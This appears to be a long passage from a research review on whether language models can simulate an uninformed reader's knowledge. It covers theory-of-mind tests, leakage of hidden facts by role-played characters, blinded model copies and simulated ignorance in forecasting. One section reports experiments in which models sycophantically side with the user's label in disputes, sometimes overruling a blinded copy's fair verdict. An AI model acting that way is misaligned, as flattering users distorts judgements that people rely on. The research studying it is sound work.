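Other results are hard to explain as models failing to use an ability they have. Adding an example question and answer to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour questions from 28.9% to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on judgement questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues gave models a table of the correct mental states for DynToM, a test in which characters' beliefs change over five scenes. The best of three small models still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. Being given each character's beliefs in each scene wasn't enough for the models to reliably answer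 questions about how those beliefs had changed.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the usual way of testing underestimates what models can achieve, but that neither reading has been established. A prompt or example that helps may have supplied part of the ability it was meant to uncover, and if none helps, a better prompt might still have worked.

### Common ground on two different maps

Story tests mostly treat being present as the same as knowing, but in conversation two people can hear the same words and understand them differently. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tests whether models notice this, using recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ slightly. In one case, the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only the lower one. When the guide says "the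 parked van", meaning the upper one, the follower thinks of the lower one.

Annotators had recorded how each person understood 13,077 such expressions. A model read the conversation and judged whether the two people understood each expression the same way. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that handles text and images. They first gave it only the conversation, then added both maps.

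With the maps, the model's overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.7%. The two people understood each other in 72.1% of cases, so always answering "yes" would have been almost as accurate. But the model caught only 51.8% of the misunderstandings and unsettled references, down from 67.7%. A written description of the landmarks had much the same effect as the pictures, while blank images made the model more cautious, so the information on the maps must have caused the shift.

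The extra information made the model better at identifying what two people could both be talking about, but worse at detecting when they weren't talking about the same thing. A model that writes to Tom with the full thread in its prompt is in a similar position, since the thread shows which backup the team means. The effect was weaker in some of the other small models that Li and colleagues tested, and much larger models may do better.

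### Acting on what others know

A few tests require models to use their partners' beliefs rather than describe them. In the game Decrypto, a player gives clues that a partner must be able to decode but an eavesdropper must not. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* found that language models did worse than people and even simple programs that compare word meanings. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse than older models on the benchmark's theory-of-mind tasks. *BASIS* (2026), which includes tasks where cooperating models each see only part of the situation, found that models generally did better when they explicitly used the mental states they inferred.

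Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs in others. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. It can let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more from one setting to another.

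This is encouraging because writers also try to create beliefs in someone's mind. Writers usually want the belief to be true, and both models and people found true beliefs easier to create than false ones. But the simulated characters take in whatever happens in front of them and never misinterpret it, whereas Tom might miss or misinterpret something.

A model can also do better in a game without understanding its opponent better. Sohail and colleagues had models and people play repeatedly against a program that adapted to their choices. Three older models earned more points when the prompt made them predict the program's next move before choosing their own. DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance. Players who changed their choice more often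 tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict.

GPT-5 gives better evidence of real adaptation. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people.

### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for characters' beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that they could read what a character believes from these numbers, separately from what is true in the story. This makes it less likely that models represent only the facts of a story and not who is mistaken about them. But a model can still fail to use a belief it represents, as SimpleToM's second and third questions show.

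You et al. traced where this fails in two models with public weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When the models wrongly answered a question about what one person thinks another believes, they mostly gave the second person's own belief. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, they would say where Ben thinks it is. When the question named four people, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been right for a shorter version of the question.

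To find the cause, You et al. blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made that answer at least 100,000 times less likely. When a model had answered a shorter question instead, blocking that paragraph had little effect, and blocking the one that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect. In those cases, the models had found an event that was relevant to the wrong person's view.

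You and colleagues then had models record only who had seen what, and had an ordinary program work out the nested beliefs from those records. With extended reasoning switched on, this raised the average for four people from 60.5% to 83.2% across the four frontier models. When given correct records, written by hand for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly. The models still have difficulty making the records, and a writer's model of a reader depends on the same kind of record-keeping.

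### From awareness to comprehension

A perfect score on SimpleToM would show that a model can work out who is unaware of a fact that the story has just pointed out. In the story about mould, the first sentence mentions the mould and the first question repeats it. Someone writing a handover note has to notice, without any such prompt, that the reader may not know what "the backup" refers to.

A model may also answer correctly despite having a poor picture of what the other person believes. *OmniToM* (2026) argues that when a model says Bob will look in the box, the answer doesn't show what else the model thinks Bob believes. *OmniToM* therefore has models write out each character's beliefs one by one. This is closer to what a writer needs, because a note can fail if Tom doesn't know any one of the things the writer assumes he knows.

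Having access to information is also different from understanding it. Tom will read every word of the note, including "HL7 feed", and most story tests would count that as knowing what it says. Whether he understands it depends on his vocabulary, his experience and how carefully he reads, and a record of who was in the room doesn't include those things. The map conversations come closer to measuring understanding because annotators recorded what each listener took the words to mean.

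Even the official answers can be doubtful when they come from a rule about who was present. In one FANToM conversation, Elena leaves after hearing about Collin's family tradition, Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina wasn't there to hear about it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and its answer is at least as convincing.

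## Can a model disregard facts in its own prompt?

In the story tests, a model answers questions about a character. A model speaking as the character must also keep what the character doesn't know out of its reply. Zhang tested this with game characters. Most of the smaller models failed and most of the leading proprietary ones succeeded, but changing the format of the prompt made several of the successful models fail.

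Games that use language models keep a record of each scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. The model receives this record and writes one character's lines. Its prompt therefore contains facts the character doesn't know, along with a statement that the character can't perceive them.

### Scoring a pair of scenes

In one scene, Mira Sen is a volunteer in an invented coastal town. Alex says that the glove is in the church, and the record marks this as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she found out about the item and its location. The twin scene is identical except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell.

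Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had Mira report the glove in the church in the first version and the broom in the stairwell in the second. When Zhang separately asked the model whether Mira had heard the remark, it correctly answered no both times.

Zhang calls the fact in the current version the target and the fact in the twin the foil. The scoring rule from the first section then gives each reply's net use of the hidden fact:

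D = I(target) − I(foil)

Each I is 1 if the reply names that fact's object or place and 0 otherwise. Both of Mira's replies score 1 − 0 = 1, so the pair averages 1, or 100 percentage points.

Regrouping the terms of that average shows how net use relates to the test for simulated ignorance:

average D = ½ [P(glove fact | glove version) − P(glove fact | broom version)] + ½ [P(broom fact | broom version) − P(broom fact | glove version)]

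Each bracket measures how much the hidden fact changes what Mira says. If the fact has no influence, both brackets are zero. But a score of zero doesn't prove the fact had no influence, because it might make Mira more evasive without her naming anything.

Of the 480 scenes, 288 involve speech that the character can't understand or can't hear. The other 192 also cover hidden actions and private messages. A program scored the replies, and human annotators agreed with its scores on 773 of the 782 replies for which they reached a clear judgement.

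### Open-weight models

Zhang ran both sets of scenes on 11 small and medium-sized open-weight models, with at most 40 billion weights each. When the record listed only the languages a character knew, net use of speech in other languages averaged 66.7 points. Net use of English speech marked as inaudible was 72.2 points. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, the characters almost never named the hidden fact, so they weren't picking it up from the rest of the scene.

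Most models used information from the speech even when they correctly identified that the character couldn't access it. Ten of the 11 correctly said whether the character could understand the speech in at least 87% of scenes, and net use was just as high in the scenes they got right. Nine models were as accurate about whether the character could hear it. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the mark for inaudible speech, which accounts for some of their leakage. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, report a similar gap between identifying what a character can't know and leaving it out, for knowledge learned in training.

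Larger models weren't necessarily better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use of foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-weight model. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 12.8 points to 69.7 at 12 billion weights, then fell to about 46 at 31 billion. The smallest models may use the speech less only because they understand it less well.

The leakage extends beyond speech. In scenes with newly invented characters, net use was 60.6 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72.0 for private messages addressed to someone else. Leakage also changed what characters did. When four models chose which of two places a character would search, moving the hidden object from place B to place A made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose A. Four exchanges of neutral conversation did little to reduce the leakage, and it increased for foreign speech.

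### Proprietary models

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, on the main speech scenes. Zhang asked them only what was said, the question that had produced the most leakage in the 11 smaller models (82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech). The table gives net use in percentage points. "Permitted use" is how often characters used the same speech when they could understand it. The last column shows how changing the prompt format affected the results for unheard speech in a second set of scenes.

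| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Permitted use | Format change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% | 0.5 → 13.0 |
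| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% | 6.2 → 67.2 |

At the lowest reasoning setting each company's service allowed, five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked and still used permitted information about 99% of the time, so a model can do this task well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. Its net use of foreign speech was 26.0 points, and it leaked even more, at 35.8 points, when the record stated directly that the character hadn't understood the speech. At high reasoning effort, its net use fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points.

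### The same scene in another format

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first set of scenes but at no more than 4 in the second, although both sets marked the speech as inaudible. To find out why, Zhang replaced parts of the second set's prompts, one at a time, with their counterparts from the first. The parts were the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the companion's question.

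Changing only the layout raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. The layout had much less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but changing the character description raised its net use from 9 to 68. On 96 new scenes, the same changes raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 96 and Qwen's from 6 to 72. Changing the question raised net use from 31 to 100 in Falcon-H1-34B and from 60 to 100 in Seed-OSS-36B.

Two proprietary models were also sensitive to format, though less so. Each of the four changes alone raised Sonnet's net use by 8 to 15 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use stayed at zero when Zhang changed only the layout or only the description, but reached 21 points when all four changed together. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

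Format can affect ordinary accuracy just as much. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This also happens in newer models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to individual words or to the surrounding context lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open-weight models. Anyone who has tested whether a model can simulate an uninformed reader should therefore test it again after changing the prompt template.

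### Why models leak

A model might use a fact it was supposed to disregard because it can't exclude it, because it doesn't treat the stated limit as a rule for its reply, or because it prioritizes giving a useful answer. None of these explanations alone fully fits the results.

Inability can't fully explain the failures, because the proprietary models disregarded facts the character didn't know, and so did Gemma-4-31B in some formats. Gemma's net use fell from about 46 points to 3 when the record included a direct statement that the character hadn't understood the foreign speech. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also reports signs of an internal mechanism for tracking who sees what. When the text describes one character as able to see another, the mechanism adds the second character's actions to what the first knows.

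It seems hard for a model to discard a statement completely once it has read it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used prompts that say a meeting is on Thursday and then correct this to Monday. In eight of nine open-weight models, the earlier statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by roughly 2 to 10, compared with a prompt in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six models, this effect remained even when the researchers stopped the answer from drawing directly on the first statement, because that statement had already influenced how the model processed the words after it, including the correction. The effect doesn't necessarily change the answer, since "Monday" may still be far more likely.

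Clearer wording reduced leakage in Zhang's scenes, which suggests that some of it comes from how models interpret the instruction. A plain sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points. In an exploratory test with four models, example replies lowered it by about 40 points. Yet six of the 11 models still leaked at 39 to 69 points with the plain sentence, which is hard to explain as misinterpretation.

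The best evidence that a model's interpretation of the request matters comes from a version of Keysar's director task for models that can read images. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a partition hides the largest of several blocks from a director, who says "move the largest block". When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, six GPT models picked the hidden block 12 to 88 points more often, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. Qwen3.8-27B also picked it more often, and its written reasoning suggests that the extra question made it more likely to interpret the request as meaning the largest block it could see itself.

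Guo and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones. After that, the models correctly reported the director's view but chose the hidden block in fewer than 1% of replies. For these models, the main difficulty was identifying whose view should decide the answer. The result is also a reason for caution about prompts that first ask a model to describe the reader's knowledge. That step can help or hurt. In an earlier study with a similar design, it raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%.

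A tendency to be helpful would explain why leakage was highest when the companion asked what had been said, with net use averaging 81.7 points. But net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, a question that a simple "no" would have fully answered. Helpfulness may add to leakage, but probably doesn't cause most of it. Giving models permission to fail doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) told models playing school pupils to reply "idk" to questions above the pupil's level. The instruction greatly reduced correct answers to such questions in two small models but barely affected a third.

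Zhang suggests that fiction in the training data is another cause. Novels and scripts often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice, so the training data includes a lot of writing from an omniscient point of view. When the open-weight models were prompted to write the character's line as the scene's author, net use was only 6 points lower than when they played the character. *Is this the real life?* (2024) also found that conversations flowed more naturally when one model had access to every character's goals than when each character's model had only that character's information. Both findings fit Zhang's suggestion, but neither shows that fiction is the cause.

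Thinking before answering rarely helped the open-weight models. Across seven of them, it lowered net use of speech the character hadn't heard by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. It made no clear difference to their use of speech in a foreign language, and GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, from 63 to 89. In one case, GLM-4.7-Flash wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still gave the location of the wallet they had mentioned.

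### How far a game character resembles a reader

Zhang's characters, like Tom, lack information that the model has in its context, and the model must work out what they would say or do without it. Zhang's task is easier than the clinic's because each scene is short, hides a single fact and explicitly states what the character can perceive. In the clinic's task, nobody marks the thread's 140 messages as unseen by Tom or lists the words whose meaning depends on them.

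In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed such explicit statements from 500 short stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog in the park, and the dog stops beside an injured person whom Mark can't see. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Two people who each answered 50 questions averaged 92%. Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knows raised their accuracy by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. These models are older than the proprietary ones in Zhang's study, so newer ones may do better. But noticing what someone can't know is closer to the task a writer faces.

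The mistakes also take different forms. A game character leaks a hidden fact by naming the glove or going to the church. A model simulating Tom may never mention the paper diary and still judge "the backup" to be clear, because the thread makes that meaning seem natural. Net use would miss this mistake, since Tom's simulated reply contains no hidden fact.

Text in a prompt can subtly influence a model's choices. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 everyday business decisions, each with a cautious and a less cautious option. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time, compared with about 1% after reading an account of problems such as defects and delays, and 83% after reading an account of things going well. Neither option was wrong, and nobody had told the model to ignore the accounts, so some of the drop to 1% may be reasonable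 caution.

In a stricter test, five open-weight models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of things not on the list, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability the models gave to the wrong product. Mentioning the wrong product made the models more likely to choose it, even when the review criticised it. For the business decisions, Zheng and colleagues also told the models to evaluate the accounts critically. This reduced the effect of the bad news by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of the good news.

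### Showing the model only what the character observes

Because instructions worked unevenly, Zhang also tried changing what was in the model's context when it replied. In the simplest method, the model first lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from that list. This cut net use in the speech scenes by about 65% on average and hardly affected permitted use. But the method depended on the model leaving the hidden fact out of its list. For foreign speech, GLM-4.7-Flash included the fact in 91% of its lists and Qwen3.5-9B in 53%.

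Letting the model filter the scene can also remove too much. In a comparison of six models, self-filtering reduced net use of private messages from 57 points to 5, but permitted use fell from 94% to 53%. Qwen3.8-27B would reduce a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) found that older models also sometimes deleted the wrong events in false-belief tests. On one set of stories, GPT-4o scored 96.5% when it spelled out what a character didn't know, and 91.5% with the better of two methods that had it first remove the events the character didn't know about.

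The most reliable method was to have a separate program build the character's view. The program kept every event in the scene record that the character could perceive and replaced each of the others with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hid the glove out of sight, for example, the model would read only that Alex appeared to put something away. Across the open-weight models, this lowered net use from 60.7 points to zero without reducing permitted use. Deleting the hidden events completely also stopped the leakage, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the program kept it.

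This method needs an accurate record of what the character can perceive. That is fairly easy for Tom, who has seen the note but none of the thread, so a model can predict his reaction from the note alone. The model that writes the note also needs the thread, because that is where it gets the fact that the backup is a paper diary.

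## Does withholding information work better than asking a model to ignore it?

A model that has read the clinic's thread can predict Tom's reaction to the note by trying to disregard the thread, or by giving the note to a copy of itself that never received the thread. Christian and Mazor compared these methods directly, and the copy worked much better. The two models they tested are now old, and Zhang's results suggest that some newer models can disregard facts that a prompt clearly marks as off limits. Using a copy also helps only if whoever writes its prompt removes the right information, which the models themselves often failed to do.

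### A model's own ignorant answer

Nobody can find out how they would have judged something before they knew the outcome. Psychologists such as Fischhoff get round this by comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't, which shows that people are biased on average but not how far off one person's answer is. People can still pretend quite well in some tasks. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players, but none of them could replay the same game without knowing the solution.

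An experimenter can run a language model once with a fact in the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two outputs shows how the fact affected that one answer.

Christian and Mazor's 65 yes-or-no scenarios came from an older dataset in which the wording itself changed with the person's race. It described a 60-year-old Black woman applying to the army as "young" and a white woman of the same age as "elderly". They rewrote each scenario as a fixed template and filled in two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out both details and used "they", and the answers to these served as the blinded baseline. For every prompt they measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes":

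L = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

An L of 0 means both answers are equally likely. The distance from the blinded answer is the absolute difference between L with race and gender in the prompt and L without them. The table gives the average distance.

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just an answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
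| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To use only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers, and asking them to answer as if they didn't know the information moved them furthest. If a blinded copy had a 50% chance of approving a loan, a shift of 1.34 towards "yes" would raise that chance to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. Either shift would make little difference if the copy already approved the loan 99.9% of the time, so the average shifts don't show how many decisions would change.

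The wording of the instructions may also account for some of the extra distance, regardless of the person's race or gender. When Zheng and colleagues told five open-weight models to evaluate outside material critically, the share of less cautious choices fell from about 43% to 34% even in prompts with no outside material. So when a reminder appears to reduce a document's influence, part of the change may be a shift in the choices the model would make without the document.

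### Equal treatment and blindness

The instructions reduced group bias, meaning a consistent difference in how a model treats two groups, even though they moved answers further from the blinded ones. Both can happen together. If an instruction added 5 to L for every applicant, race and gender would make no difference, but every answer would be further from the blinded one. Something like this seems to have happened, because the instruction to answer as if they didn't know made both models much more likely to say "yes", particularly where their blinded copies would have said "no".

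Group bias fell only partly, and both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants slightly, but it was clearly biased against them when answering as if it didn't know their gender.

The last row of the table comes from a more elaborate prompt, which asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender. Christian and Mazor filled in a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it, then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the rewrite. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers, but they were still far from the blinded answers. GPT-4.1 was too likely to answer "yes", and Qwen was too likely to answer "no".

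A simulated Tom could go wrong in the same way. He might pass the test for simulated ignorance by giving the same answer whether "the backup" is a diary or a spreadsheet, but that answer could still differ from what someone who had never seen the thread would say.

### Letting a model call its copy

Christian and Mazor then gave both models a tool that sends any text to a fresh copy of the same model, a method they call self-calling. The model reads the full scenario, writes a version without race and gender, and sends it to the copy. It reads the copy's answer and then gives its own.

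The models called their copies in only a minority of cases. When the prompt told them to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 called its copy 24% of the time. When the prompt asked how they would have decided without knowing race and gender, the rates were 8% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-4.1. When it told them not to discriminate, they made almost no calls.

The models also redacted inconsistently. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy in either of the first two conditions, but "he" or "she" revealed the gender in 33% of its calls when it was told to ignore that information, and in 18% in the other condition. For Qwen, these figures were 78% and 65%, and it sometimes stated the race or gender outright. Some calls also left out the question.

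Christian and Mazor therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and showed the models their copies' answers to the redacted prompts. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, this brought their answers closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction and no copy, and no significant group bias remained. This result depends on people having redacted the copy's prompt.

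### When models overrule the copy

A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. A model that judged the accounts on their content would support the same person regardless of which account was labeled "my side".

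The label changed both models' support for the same position, by 16.1 on the log scale for Qwen and by 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 when it was given instructions. Two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9.

For the blinded copies, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, and Qwen also accepted favourable verdicts more often. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may go too far, because the model giving the final answer can still see which side is the user's, and the label may simply sway it again. In either case, recording the copy's answer before an informed model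 can revise it would preserve the blinded judgement.

### Filtering a story first

Some years earlier, *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a method that withholds information on theory-of-mind tests by using two prompts. The first asks the model which events in a story a character knows about. The second contains only those events and asks the test question. In the paper's example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and the question is which kind of latte she thinks the customer got. The second prompt omits the swap, so the model can't use it.

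GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse when it was given both steps, filtering the story and answering the question, in a single prompt that included the whole story. On false-belief questions from two collections of stories, it scored 59% and 51% this way, compared with 81% and 71% with separate prompts. When people did the filtering, it scored 96% on both. Most of its errors with separate prompts therefore came from choosing what to withhold.

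Later tests found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *UniToMBench*, Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025) tested SimToM on ten kinds of task. GPT-4o improved on seven, but its score on false beliefs, which SimToM was designed to improve, fell from 89.5% to 79.5%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B got worse on all ten. Thiyagarajan and colleagues suggest that the first step can lead a model to invent beliefs for the character. Wilf and colleagues had also seen this with questions about real blog posts, where the filtered view sometimes relied on something that wasn't in the post.

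It is also easy to reimplement SimToM, the method in *Think Twice*, without withholding any information. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports almost no benefit from SimToM on Hi-ToM and mixed results on another test, but its second prompt included the full story along with the filtered notes and told the model to use only the notes, so it tested asking a model to ignore information. In Zhang's version, a program removed what a game character couldn't perceive. This stopped the leakage completely because the model didn't have to do the filtering and never saw the original.

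### What newer models change

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. The best evidence that asking a model to ignore information can now be enough comes from Zhang's scenes, where GPT-6 Sol and several other leading models leaked almost no information. However, those scenes explicitly stated what the character couldn't perceive.

Keeping information from influencing a model's judgement is harder. In Zheng and colleagues' business decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time without extra material, but almost never after reading an account of things going wrong. The researchers hadn't told it to disregard the account, so this doesn't show that such an instruction would have failed. They tested reminders only on smaller open-weight models, where an instruction to stay objective reduced the gap between the effects of opposing Reddit opinions by only 15%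 to 20%. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), an instruction to ignore irrelevant details gave no consistent benefit, and it increased their effect in two small models.

A related problem affects models that grade texts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also included a random number below the pass mark of 4, presented as a score from an earlier round. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. They tested a warning to disregard the earlier score on only one combination of model and task, and it didn't reduce the shift.

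Models don't follow everything in a prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models grading answers often ignored a wrong reference answer, and concludes that the effect of misleading information depends on the task and on the information's form. But a writer can't easily predict whether a model will ignore a piece of information, and withholding it removes the need to predict. Zheng and colleagues also propose making final decisions in a fresh context that contains only the relevant facts. They haven't tested this, and they warn that the step that selects those facts could drop or distort some of them.

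### Building a blinded reader

For Tom's note, the copy's prompt could read:

> Tom handles front-desk staffing for a chain of clinics and joins a project there on Monday. This note is all he has been told about the project: [the note]. A receptionist asks him how to record new appointments on Monday morning. What does he tell them?

The prompt describes Tom's job because a real reader brings some knowledge to a text, and a copy without that knowledge would complain about missing information that Tom already has. If he had also received an agenda or an email about the project, the prompt would include that too. The prompt states the question in full, since the copy has no conversation to get it from.

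The copy's context has to exclude the thread and anything derived from it. That includes the manager's request to the writing model, which may explain what the note is supposed to convey, and summaries that the software carries over from earlier sessions. Small clues can be enough, as the pronouns were in Christian and Mazor's experiment. A file called "paper diary instructions" would reveal what "the backup" means, and so would the question "Does Tom realise that the backup is the diary?"

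The swap test can catch such clues before the copy reads anything. The tester keeps the draft fixed and has the rest of the copy's prompt prepared twice, once from the real thread and once from an altered thread in which the backup is a spreadsheet. The two prompts should be identical, and any difference may reveal the hidden fact. The test is most useful when a model prepares the prompt, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the clue.

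After a revision, the draft should go to a new copy of the model, without the old draft or the previous copy's verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results are one reason. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) provides another. It had a reviewing model ask the author questions, receive answers and review the text again. In the extra rounds, the model produced false alarms faster than it found real errors, and it began to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. Answering a copy's questions also tells it things that Tom won't know.

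The evidence that a fresh copy finds more faults in a text is weaker than the evidence that it avoids bias. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model reviewed work better in a new session, with only the finished text, than in the session that had produced it. On 30 documents with 150 known errors, the new session scored 28.6% and the old one 24.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), excluded one run of uncertain origin and put the old session at 27.1%, which leaves a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the errors presumably didn't depend on what the reviewer had read before. A blinded reader has a clearer advantage with faults that do, such as "the backup", but these experiments didn't test them.

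### What the copy still knows

A fresh copy of the model still has its knowledge from training, so it will read "HL7 feed" without difficulty. It may also find a sentence natural because it would have phrased it the same way.

This makes the copy's failures more informative than its successes. If the copy can't work out what happened at Leeds, Tom probably can't either, unless he knows something that the prompt left out. If it tells reception to save the booking data, it has misread "backup", and that word needs replacing. Even if it interprets every sentence correctly, the note may still contain terms that the model learned in training but Tom never did.

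## Can a model disregard what it learned in training?

Withholding the clinic's thread from a model doesn't remove knowledge it gained in training, such as what an HL7 feed is. One alternative is to tell the model to answer as someone without that knowledge. In experiments, such instructions have changed models' descriptions of their own knowledge more reliably than the judgements that depend on it.

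This is also harder to test, because an experimenter can change a fact in the thread but has no second copy of the model that learned a different meaning for HL7. Asking the simulated Tom whether he knows what HL7 is isn't conclusive, because his "no" comes from the same simulation being tested. Two groups of researchers found a comparison in things the models really didn't know about. One used events that happened after the models' training, and the other used products that don't exist. The models' answers about these show roughly what simulated ignorance should look like.

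### Forecasting events the model remembers

Testing a model's forecasts can mean waiting years for the results, so some people ask about past events instead and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

Nine models were asked 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The prompt told them to use only what they knew before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had an answer yet. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen them in training and had to simulate ignorance. The answers to the other 276 came after the latest cutoff, so the models really didn't know them.

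Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. One question was whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that about one country signed each month, which makes the chance of at least one signature 63%, and answered 67%. No country signed, so it scored 0.67², or about 0.45. The same model answered 100% when asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, and got a perfect score of 0. Its reasoning mentioned that Turkey and Hungary had ratified, which it was supposed to disregard.

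Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions than on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is the hardest for models to suppress.

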